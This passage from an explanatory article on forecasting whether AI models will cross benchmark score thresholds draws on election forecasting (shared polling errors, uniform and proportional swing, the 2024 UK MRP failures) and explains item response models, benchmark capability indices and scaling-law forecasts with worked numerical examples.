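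Votamatic, which gave Trump a 12 percent chance of winning in 2016, had also treated the 2012 election as reassuring. Barack Obama did better than the polls predicted in eight of that year's 15 close states and Mitt Romney did better in the other seven, so polling errors looked nearly independent. In 2016 Trump's margins were on average five points better than the polls suggested, and he won states where Clinton had led by two, five and seven points. Errors that cancel in one election are weak evidence that they will cancel in the next, just as one AI model scoring close to its forecast total is weak evidence about the next model.

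Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) notes that FiveThirtyEight's simulations allowed for shared errors, so they gave upsets in all three of Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan a much higher chance than multiplying the separate chances would. If each upset had a 20 percent chance, all three would happen less than 1 percent of the time if they were independent, but 20 percent of the time if they always happened together.

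A larger shared error also makes the result in each state less certain. Novak found that five wrongly called states was the most likely number under FiveThirtyEight's probabilities but at the high end of what was plausible under Wang's. The two forecasts therefore gave states different probabilities, even though they made the same calls. Similarly, a benchmark forecaster who becomes less sure how strong a future model will be should usually move the item forecasts closer to one half and widen the range for the total.

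One election can't show that 29 percent was the right probability for a Trump win. Novak compares two forecasts by dividing the probability one gave to the actual result by the probability the other gave, and gets odds of 18 to 1 in favour of FiveThirtyEight's model. FiveThirtyEight actually gave Trump 29 percent, which makes the odds 29 to 1. Against Wang's revised forecast, which gave Trump 7 percent, they are only about 4 to 1.

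A forecast that allows for shared error can still be wrong if it gets the pattern of correlations wrong. In 2020 the statistician Andrew Gelman examined 40,000 of FiveThirtyEight's simulated elections. His post on the blog Statistical Modeling, *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*, reports a correlation of 0.81 between the results in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, but 0.03 between New Jersey and Alaska and −0.42 between Washington and Mississippi. In the simulations where Trump won New Jersey, which would have been a major upset, he won Alaska 58 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent in the rest.

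Gelman thought this was backwards, since a Trump win in New Jersey would probably mean that the polls were wrong everywhere. Low correlations make state errors cancel in the national total. To get a realistic spread for the total anyway, forecasters have to make each state too uncertain, which may be why the model gave Joe Biden a 2 percent chance in Alabama. Silver replied that the correlations came from detailed data and that the criticisms were "more debatable than wrong". Gelman's general point is sound either way, because a forecast can have a sensible range for the total and poor probabilities for the items. A benchmark forecaster who adjusts only the range for the total could make the same mistake.

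### One benchmark, two test setups

In AI testing, a shared error can come from the test itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. It gives credit for finishing and for using few actions. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, tests models in two setups. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve hidden reasoning between steps and condense long histories.

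In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It scored 100 percent in the adapted setup, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The difference of almost 30 points comes from the choice of setup, which affects every game.

The effect had been even larger two months earlier, for GPT-6 Astra. Its best scores were 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in the adapted one. When ARC Prize set the model to use little reasoning, the scores were 17.5 percent and 98 percent, respectively. A forecaster who judged the model's ability well could still have been wrong about most of the games.

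The choice of setup can also distort a trend. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95 percent in September, but the two figures come from different setups. The July figure comes from the standard setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, as The Decoder reports. In that setup, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. That is still a very fast rise, but more than a third of the apparent gain came from the change of setup.

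The standard setup compares models under the same conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both. Suppose a forecaster had predicted GPT-6.2 Astra's score in each setup perfectly, but didn't know which one would count towards a threshold of 90 percent. If each setup were equally likely to count, the expected score would be about 85 percent and the probability of crossing the threshold would be 50 percent. A bell curve centred on 85 would describe this forecast poorly, because the score would be either 70 or 100.

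## One shift applied to every item

To allow for a shared error, a forecaster needs a rule for how far it moves each item. British election forecasters have long relied on a simple rule called uniform national swing. LSE's *Presenting a new model for forecasting the 2015 General Election* gives the example that if the Conservatives lose three percentage points across the UK, the rule assumes they lose three points in each constituency. The forecaster makes the same kind of adjustment to every party's share at the last election, then sees who comes first in each seat.

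The rule needs only one number per party to turn a national poll into a forecast for every seat. According to *Breaking the swingometer* (Fisher and Dibden, 2024), the rule worked so well for the big parties after the Second World War that broadcasters built the swingometer, their election-night dial, around it. Hanretty knows of no standard reference that establishes the rule (*Why is the MRP so variable*, 2024). He calls it an "odd stylised fact", partly because it can predict that a party will win a negative number of votes.

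### Uniform and proportional swing

Negative vote projections became a practical problem before the UK general election of July 2024. Polls had the Conservatives falling 24 points, from 45 percent to 21. Fisher and Dibden counted 102 constituencies where the party had won less than 24 percent last time, so it could not lose 24 points there. Hanretty assumed a drop of 20 points and found almost 90 seats with a negative Conservative vote, totaling nearly 350,000 negative votes. If the party lost less than the national average in those seats, it had to lose about one point more than the average elsewhere.

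Proportional swing avoids this by assuming that a party loses the same fraction of its vote in every seat. A party that falls from 45 to 21 percent loses 53 percent of its vote. A Conservative share of 60 percent in a seat would drop to 28, compared with 36 under uniform swing, and a share of 20 percent would drop to about 9 instead of −4.

The choice between uniform and proportional swing matters a lot for the total, because under proportional swing a party that is losing support loses the most votes in the seats it is defending. Uniform swing applied to the June 2024 polls gave the Conservatives around 190 seats. Forecasts using multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), which mostly showed something closer to proportional swing, gave them fewer than 100 on average. MRP uses a large poll to estimate how different kinds of people vote in different kinds of area, then applies those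 estimates to the population of each constituency.

Focaldata's *Why are all the election MRPs so different?* (2024) changes where the Conservatives lose votes in other pollsters' forecasts while keeping the party's national share the same. Under proportional swing, YouGov's forecast falls from 140 Conservative seats to 96, a difference due entirely to where the party loses its votes.

Neither uniform nor proportional swing fits every past election. Focaldata found that British swings since the 1970s were close to uniform when a party lost few votes and more proportional when it lost many. Labour's 18-point loss in Scotland in 2015 was broadly proportional and left it with one seat there. In Canada in 1993, the Progressive Conservatives did even worse in their strongest areas than proportional swing implied, and fell from 169 seats to 2. But the British Conservatives' 11-point loss in 1997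 was fairly uniform in most seats. The Liberal Democrats lost about two-thirds of their vote in 2015 and would have lost every seat under proportional swing, but they kept as many as uniform swing implied because their sitting MPs had personal support.

A more plausible rule can also be less accurate. *On measuring two-party partisan bias in unbalanced states* (2020) reports that proportional swing had three times the error of uniform swing in one database of US elections, even though uniform swing, unlike proportional swing, can produce vote shares below zero or above 100 percent.

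### How Survation's 2024 forecast failed

The pollster Survation's final MRP model forecast gave Labour 470 seats, with a 95 percent range of 439 to 500, and put the chance of Labour winning fewer than 418, its 1997 total, at close to zero. In *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem*, Hanretty (2024), who worked on the model, compared the forecast with the results available the day after the election, in which Labour had 411 seats.

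The forecast put Labour's national vote share at 40.7 percent, six points above the actual 34.7. To see how much of the seat error this explained, Hanretty reweighted the survey responses to match the parties' actual national shares and ran the model again. Labour's median forecast fell to 406 seats, with a range of 366 to 448. The Conservatives rose from 68 seats to 112, close to the 121 they won. So the model was good at turning national shares into seats, and most of the error came from a single wrong input that affected nearly every constituency.

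Before the vote, Hanretty had said the forecast could fail if the national shares were wrong or if the model put the votes in the wrong places. He considered the national shares the greater risk but saw little evidence of a problem with them. The forecast included some uncertainty about these shares, but its range for Labour was only 38 to 43 percent. The allowance for a shared error was too small, as it was in Wang's forecast of the 2016 US election.

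Hanretty also calculated what uniform swing would have predicted from the model's own national shares, applied separately in England, Scotland and Wales.

| | Result | Survation's model | Uniform swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour seats | 411 | 470 | 379 |
| Conservative seats | 121 | 68 | 195 |
| Liberal Democrat seats | 71 | 59 | 36 |
| Typical error in a party's local share | | 5.55 points | 7.61 points |

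Uniform swing came closer to Labour's total, but it was much worse in individual constituencies and slightly worse on seats across all parties. It did well on Labour because the party's forecast national share was too high, which partly offset the error from spreading its votes in a way that won too few seats. When Hanretty supplied the true national shares, the typical local error was 5.08 points for the model and 7.07 for uniform swing. A benchmark forecast can also get the total right through cancelling errors, so it is worth checking against item results as well.

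Removing the negative votes is not enough to prevent this kind of failure. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan designed a swing model for the 2015 election that could not produce negative votes, but it was still overconfident and had a total error of 110 seats. Small shared shifts matter most when many contests are close. Bunting reports in *Forecasting a multiparty majoritarian election with a volatile electorate* that the 2024 MRP forecasts had, on average, 151 of 632 seats with a margin below five points. The forecasts' totals for Labour ranged from 418 to 516 seats.

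### Item response models

Test scores have the same problem as vote shares. If a model has an 88 percent chance on an easy item and its successor solves 16 more items per hundred, adding 16 points to every item gives an impossible 104 percent. Item response models, which psychologists developed for human exams, avoid this by applying the shift on a different scale. The simplest is the one-parameter or Rasch model:

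chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The chance is 73 percent if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty and 88 percent if it is two units higher.

In the Rasch model, raising ability by one unit multiplies the odds of success on every item by about 2.7, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The model is therefore a form of uniform swing applied to odds instead of percentages. Items near 50 percent gain the most percentage points, while those near 0 or 100 barely change.

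Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties from a table of which models solved which items. A program searches for the values that make those results most probable. The probabilities depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty would not change them.

The two-parameter model lets items respond unequally:

chance of success = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

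The slope, which psychologists call discrimination, measures how sharply an item separates weak models from strong ones. If an item has a difficulty of 1.5 and a model's ability rises from 1 to 2, the model's chance of success rises from 44 to 56 percent with a slope of 0.5, from 38 to 62 percent with a slope of 1, and from 27 to 73 percent with a slope of 2.

Benchmark items seem to respond unequally. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the models on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in eleven languages, and on exam questions from MMLU. The two-parameter model fitted better in all eleven languages and in every MMLU subject group listed for English and German. But the comparison used the same data the models were fitted to, which favours a model with more adjustable numbers, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Adding a third parameter, which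 allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, made little further difference.

The one-parameter model can still predict well. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) tests it on families of AI models that were left out when estimating the difficulties. On LegalBench (law), MedQA (medicine) and MATH (mathematics), it worked about as well as or better than using the score on a sample of questions. On the translation benchmark WMT-14, it was much worse than every other method. A forecaster can reasonably start with one parameter, but should check how well it predicts the results of models left out of the estimates.

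### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 40 items of difficulty −1, 40 of difficulty 1.5 and 20 of difficulty 3, and all the slopes are 1. A rule applies to any model that solves at least 60 items. A forecaster gives the next model a 25 percent chance of having ability 0, a 50 percent chance of ability 1 and a 25 percent chance of ability 2.

| Ability | Chance on easy items | Chance on middle items | Chance on hard items | Most-likely count | Expected total | Chance of 60 or more |
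|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 percent | 18 percent | 5 percent | 40 | 37 | almost none |
| 1 | 88 percent | 38 percent | 12 percent | 40 | 53 | 4 percent |
| 2 | 95 percent | 62 percent | 27 percent | 80 | 68 | 99 percent |
| Uncertain | 86 percent | 39 percent | 14 percent | 40 | 53 | 27 percent |

At ability 1 the most-likely count is 13 items below the expected total, and at ability 2 it is about 12 above. When ability reaches 1.5, the chance of success on each of the 40 middle items passes one half, so the most-likely count gains all 40 at once and doubles. The expected total rises by only 16 between ability 1 and ability 2.

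The last row is the actual forecast, since the forecaster doesn't know the model's ability. Each item forecast in that row is the probability-weighted average over the three abilities. Only the easy items have forecasts above one half, so adding up the most likely results gives 40, which looks safely below the threshold. Adding up the item forecasts instead gives an expected total of about 53.

If the forecaster treats these averaged forecasts as independent, the standard deviation of the total is about 4 items and the crossing probability is about 5 percent. But a model with ability 2 would do better on all three groups of items at once. Allowing for that gives

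0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.99 ≈ 0.27

The crossing probability is now 27 percent, more than five times as high, although none of the item forecasts has changed. Nearly all of that 27 percent comes from the possibility that the model is strong. The standard deviation of the total is now almost 12 items. For a threshold of 45, which is below the expected total, the shared ability lowers the crossing probability from 98 to 75 percent.

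The crossing probability depends heavily on how uncertain the forecaster is about the model's ability. If the forecaster instead assigned probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 percent to abilities 0, 1 and 2, the expected total would still be about 53, but the crossing probability would fall from 27 to 13 percent. Unequal slopes matter less here. With the original probabilities, giving the middle items a slope of 2 lowers the crossing probability to 25 percent, and a slope of one half raises it to 31 percent.

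### Simulating the total

With many possible abilities, the easiest way to do this calculation is by simulation:

1. Estimate each item's difficulty, and its slope if there are enough data, from the results of earlier models.
2. Choose a range of abilities for the future model and give each a probability. The range should be wide enough to cover the errors of past forecasts.
3. Draw one ability at random from that range.
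4. Use the ability to calculate the chance of success on every item.
5. Draw a success or failure for each item from its chance, and count the successes.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 10,000 times.
7. Take the average count as the expected total, and the share of runs that reach the threshold as the crossing probability.

In the example, 10,000 runs would estimate the 27 percent with a standard error of less than half a percentage point. The standard error reflects only the randomness of the simulation, so more runs can't fix a poor range of abilities or wrong difficulties.

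Each run must draw the ability only once. If a program draws a new ability for each item, strong draws on some items cancel weak draws on others, and the answer goes back to about 5 percent. This mistake is easy to miss because the item forecasts and the expected total are still correct.

The fifth step treats items as independent once the ability is known. If some items share a text or a codebase, the forecaster may also need to draw a random shift once per cluster in every run and add it to the ability for the items in that cluster.

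*Reconciling District Prediction Markets and Seat-Count Buckets in U.S. Midterm Elections* (Tan and Xiao, 2026) uses essentially the same structure without random draws. The prediction market Kalshi sold contracts on each of the 435 US House races and on the total number of Democratic seats. Tan and Xiao assumed that one national factor affects all districts. They calculated the exact distribution of the seat total for each of 33 values of that factor, then took a weighted average of the distributions.

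When Tan and Xiao treated the districts as independent, the distribution of the total was much narrower than the one implied by the market for total seats. To match the prices of July 30, 2026 closely, they had to add a shared national factor, lower the Democrats' odds by the same proportion in every contested district, and flatten the probabilities from the market for total seats. Lowering the odds this way is equivalent to lowering ability in the Rasch model. A good match is not very surprising when three adjustable numbers have to fit twelve ranges of seats. It shows that the two sets of prices can be made consistent, but doesn't show that either was accurate.

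For AI benchmarks, a separate forecast of the total could serve the same purpose. If experts who forecast the total directly give a much wider range than the item forecasts imply when items are assumed to be independent, the difference suggests how uncertain the experts are about the model's ability. The difference may also arise because they are worse at one of the two forecasting tasks.

### Predicting scores from a few questions

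*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test of this approach on language models so far. It used results from 6,612 checkpoints (versions of models saved during training) on 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. The models had between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, and each was trained on one of 25 data mixtures. The test was to predict from the smaller models which mixtures would give the best scores at 1 billion parameters.

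Truong and colleagues used five mixtures to estimate the difficulty and slope of every question. For the other 20, they estimated each checkpoint's ability from only 50 questions per benchmark, choosing the most informative question given the previous answers. They then extended the trend in ability to the largest size and averaged the chances of success on all the questions to get the expected score. The best version used the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer rather than only whether it answered correctly.

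They measured success by decision accuracy, the share of pairs of mixtures that a method put in the right order. On MMLU and the science question sets ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, the item response method matched the best conventional method, which used all the questions. It did better than the alternatives on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA.

The method found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to questions that are too similar. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge, and the slopes varied less too, so each answer gave little information about a model's ability. Each BoolQ question also has only two possible answers, which makes results noisy. Truong and colleagues see this as a property of the benchmarks rather than a limitation of the method, but it still limits a forecaster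 whose threshold is on one of those benchmarks.

In another experiment, closer to what a threshold forecaster needs, Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into easy and hard halves. They estimated ability from the easy half alone and used it to predict how scores on the hard half would rise with training. The predictions followed the real curves well. Ability estimated on ARC Easy also predicted scores on ARC Challenge. The two benchmarks rank models almost identically, and the abilities estimated from them have a correlation of 0.99.

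Smaller experiments with 12 language models gave similar results for pass@k, the chance of solving an item in at least one of k attempts. The correlation between abilities on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, was lower, at 0.80.

These results support using one ability to predict many items, but they don't test predicted probabilities of crossing a threshold. Decision accuracy depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it could be perfect even if every predicted score were ten points too high. The predicted curves are single lines, and Truong and colleagues did not check how often scores crossed a given level when the method gave them a 20 or 80 percent chance of doing so. Earlier models had also answered the hard questions, so the difficulty of those questions was already known. A forecaster working on a new benchmark wouldn't have that information.

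Estimating item difficulties can take a lot of data. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the one-parameter model needed right and wrong answers from at least 64 test-takers to recover the difficulties of 100 items accurately. Two test-takers were enough when the model was fitted to each one's chance of success on each item, measured with a typical error of one percentage point. But measuring a 50 percent chance that precisely takes about 2,500 attempts at the item, which would be very expensive for long programming tasks. A few repeated attempts are still more informative than one.

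### One ability across many benchmarks

Forecasters often have only total scores, because the results on individual items are not public. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. Each AI model gets one capability value, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The formula then predicts a model's score on the benchmark rather than its chance of success on one item. The slope depends largely on how much the items vary in difficulty. If a benchmark has both very easy and very hard items, scores rise slowly over a wide range of capability.

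Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had been tested on all the same benchmarks, but there was enough overlap to put them on a common scale. The predicted scores explained on average 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. These figures measure the fit to known scores, not the accuracy of forecasts. Ho and colleagues also extended the trend in the best models' capabilities from September 2024, a date they chose as a hard case. The trend slightly underestimated the following year's capabilities, probably because developers had begun to release reasoning models. This is an example of a shared error, since the new training methods improved scores on many benchmarks at once.

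The research group Epoch AI, where several of these researchers work, now publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. New data can change the scores of old models, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, so a forecaster should record which version of the index a forecast uses.

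Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

A model slightly above the shared difficulty can therefore reach a threshold of 60 percent more easily on ARC-AGI, where it needs an index of about 147, than on WeirdML, where it needs between 150 and 151. If a forecaster expects an index of 145 with a standard deviation of 5, the expected scores are both close to 49 percent, but the probability of reaching the threshold is about 32 percent on ARC-AGI and 14 percent on WeirdML. These probabilities leave out the scatter of real scores around the curve, which Epoch AI's method estimates separately for each benchmark.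 A simulation should include it.

Epoch AI also publishes a 90 percent range for each model's index. Like a clustered standard error, this range covers only existing models, so it would be far too narrow for a model due next year.

The method works with whole benchmarks and produces no item forecasts, so nobody can check which items a prediction got wrong. The weights also depend partly on how researchers group the questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its questions' influence on the index.

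### Where one ability number fails

In the one- and two-parameter models, a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. Real models do not always fit this pattern. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two large models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy was better at judging the order of adjectives and Smaug was better at logical deduction.

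Some of the differences had little to do with reasoning. Two versions of a smaller model had nearly equal scores on a task about humorous changes to names. One did about 30 percentage points better when the correct answer was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. If correct answers were spread evenly across the letters, the total score would not show this difference, but a new edition with more correct answers at A would favour the first version without any change in ability.

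A single number can summarize much of a model's performance across benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, or 0.79 within a subject category and 0.68 between categories. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single general factor accounts for about half the variation in scores. A weaker second factor separates models that are good at long tasks with tools from those good at vision and mathematics, with Anthropic's Claude models at one end and several OpenAI models at the other. This factor was only borderline significant, but it is consistent with the prediction errors that Ho and colleagues found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding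 images.

Uneven skills usually reduce the spread of a total, because a model can be stronger than expected at one skill and weaker at another. Suppose that in the worked example, half of each group of items depends on one ability and half on another, and the two abilities vary independently with the same 25, 50 and 25 percent chances. The chance of solving at least 60 items then falls from 27 to 23 percent. The effect is larger for a threshold further from the expected total, so the chance of solving at least 70 falls from about 10 percent to under 3 percent, because both abilities would have to be high.

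Forecasters can model several abilities instead of one, but this takes more data. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools, and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than the one-ability version. But only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and separate runs of the program produced different sets of four abilities. The runs matched only after the developers added assumptions, such as that a new release usually improves on the previous one in the same family. The resulting ranges were wider than the data justified, which would pull crossing probabilities too far towards one half.

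New tools cause a different problem. Programming agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give each part its own ability:

chance of success = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty)

This can predict how a known model will do in a known scaffold even if nobody has tested them together, but it doesn't work if either is missing from the data, and in a threshold forecast both often are. In the worked example, a new scaffold that raised a model's ability from 1 to 1.5 would increase its expected total from 53 to 61 and its probability of crossing the threshold from 4 to 61 percent. A forecaster should therefore widen the range of abilities if the developer might use a new scaffold. Even that may not be enough for a tool that helps with only some items, such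 as a web browser.

The standard models also can't estimate the difficulty of an item that nobody has tested. Ge and colleagues predict a programming task's difficulty from its text, its solution, its tests and the surrounding code. On all four benchmarks they studied, this worked better than assuming an agent is equally likely to solve every task. *Beyond Scores* (2026) uses several abilities to predict results on unseen mathematics questions. Given a random item that a model solved and a random item that it failed, the method assigns the solved item a higher probability of success more than 81 percent of the time within a benchmark and 77 to 81 percent across benchmarks.

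Ge and colleagues use the same measure, which checks only whether the forecasts are in the right order. If the odds on every item were ten times too high, their score on this measure would be unchanged, but the forecast total could be far off. A forecaster who uses predicted difficulties should also compare the sum of the probabilities with the number of items solved.

Ge and colleagues also round some of their data. Agents attempted each task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 several times, and the main analysis counts a task as solved if at least half of the attempts succeeded. This is reasonable for studying which tasks are hard, and Ge and colleagues repeated the experiment with every attempt included. But an agent that succeeds on 60 percent of its attempts at every task would have a perfect record in the rounded data. A forecaster who estimated difficulties from that data would reintroduce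 the rounding error before adding up any probabilities.

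## What scaling studies show about items and totals

Item response models forecast the total from the items. AI developers more often start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because they can choose it in advance. They train a series of smaller models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extend it to the model they plan to build.

### From training compute to a benchmark score

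The usual forecast has two steps. The first predicts the model's loss from its compute, and the second predicts the benchmark score from the loss. Truong and colleagues write the two steps as

loss = α ÷ computeᵝ + γ

score = a × σ(b × (loss − l₀)) + c

where σ is the S-shaped function from the Rasch model and researchers fit the other letters to the smaller models.

The loss measures how well a model predicts text. For a single token (a word or part of a word), it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 37 percent gives a loss of 1, and certainty gives a loss of 0. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text, or over the correct answers to a benchmark's questions.

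The average loss does not show how the loss is spread over the items. Suppose a benchmark has two questions with one-token answers, and the model draws each answer at random from its own probabilities. If the correct answers have losses of 0.1 and 3, their probabilities are 90 and 5 percent, and the expected pass rate is 48 percent. If both have a loss of 1.55, the average loss is the same, but the expected pass rate is only 21 percent. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, attribute the difference to the order of averaging and taking logarithms. The expected pass rate is the average of the probabilities, whereas the average loss is the average of their negative logarithms. The average loss therefore gives a close estimate of the pass rate only when the items are similarly difficult.

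Multiple-choice tests lose more information. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed individual questions from twelve benchmarks through each stage of scoring, using five families of models. On the science benchmark ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the listed answers reduced the share of questions with a correlation that high to 40 percent. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

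A model's score on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose it gives the correct answer to a four-way question a probability of 40 percent. If each wrong answer has 20 percent, the model chooses correctly. If one wrong answer has the remaining 60 percent, the model chooses that one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues point out that shifts in probability among the wrong answers don't average out over a benchmark, so a forecaster would have to predict them question by question.

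A model that always picks its most probable answer will get the question right every time or wrong every time. The item forecast is therefore the forecaster's probability that the correct answer will be the model's most probable one, not the 40 percent in this example. It could be 10 percent or 90 percent, depending on what the forecaster knows about the wrong answers.

### Errors that cancel in a total

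David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) tests compute-based forecasts on 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, over a 100,000-fold range of compute. Owen fitted an S-shaped curve to the weaker models' results and used it to predict the stronger models' results, which he had set aside. Predictions of overall scores at ten times as much compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points, and the error grew as the predictions reached further.

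Single tasks in the BIG-Bench collection, each a set of questions, were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10 percent, but the errors were fat-tailed, with some much larger, especially on multiple-choice tasks. These back-tests came before reasoning models, so the error sizes describe older models. There is a more general reason why totals are easier to predict than their parts.

Suppose a benchmark consists of 23 tasks, as BIG-Bench Hard does. Each task forecast has two errors. One is shared by all the tasks, because the model may be stronger or weaker than expected, and has a standard deviation of 5 points. The other is separate for each task and has a standard deviation of 18 points. Unrelated errors combine through their squares, so the typical errors are

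single task: √(5² + 18²) ≈ 19 points

average of the 23 tasks: √(5² + 18² ÷ 23) ≈ 6 points

Averaging across tasks shrinks the part of the forecast error that is separate for each task from 18 points to less than 4, because tasks that go better than forecast offset tasks that go worse. The part that all tasks share stays at 5 points, however many tasks there are.

These numbers are invented, and Epoch AI gives no average error for single tasks to compare them with, but they show that a forecaster can be badly wrong about most tasks and still come close on the total. The shared error is easy to overlook because it accounts for only 7 percent of the variance of a single task's error, even though it accounts for 64 percent of the variance of the average's error. Somebody who saw 19-point errors on single tasks and assumed they were independent would expect an error of about 4 points in the average.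 With a forecast average of 50 and a threshold of 60, they would put the probability of crossing at half a percent, when it should be about 5 percent.

A total can also follow a smooth trend when its items don't. If each item switched abruptly from failure to success at its own level of compute, no single item would have a trend to fit. But the total would rise gradually as long as those levels were well spread out.

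Epoch AI extended the curve for BIG-Bench to a threshold of 80 percent, which it took as human-level performance. The trend reached the threshold at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI gave a roughly 90 percent chance that a model would reach it by 5 × 10²⁶, about eight times as many. A forecaster who reported only the point where the trend crosses the threshold would have left out a great deal of uncertainty.

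### Why steady progress can look sudden

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and the change between them is sharp and hard to predict. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many such jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is correct. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of credit is p¹⁰. Digits are not really independent, but the formula roughly matches models' actual scores.

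The table applies this to an invented benchmark of 100 such items, all equally hard.

| Chance of each digit | Average correct digits per item | Expected total | Most-likely count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 60 percent | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 70 percent | 7 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 80 percent | 8 | 10.7 | 0 |
| 90 percent | 9 | 34.9 | 0 |
| 95 percent | 9.5 | 59.9 | 100 |

The number of correct digits rises steadily, but because scoring is all-or-nothing, the expected total on the benchmark hardly moves at first and then rises steeply. Counting the most likely result on each item adds a second all-or-nothing step, so the forecast jumps from 0 to 100 when the chance of getting each digit right passes 93 percent, even though the expected total doesn't jump there.

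Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers seemed to jump with model size, but the same outputs improved smoothly when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. On BIG-Bench, more than 92 percent of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the correct choice had the highest probability.

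The choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and the exam benchmark C-Eval began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even on continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to do addition from different random starting points, and their results fell into separate clusters, again on a continuous measure. For models like these, the average over many training runs would poorly predict the result of any single run.

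A smoother measure gives a forecaster an earlier signal because it shows progress while the strict score is still near zero. But if the rule applies to the strict score, the forecaster still has to convert the predicted value into a chance of full credit on each item. In the table, the model is far below a threshold of 30 items at 80 percent per digit but has probably passed it at 90 percent.

### Forecasts from pass rates on items

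OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind, made before GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

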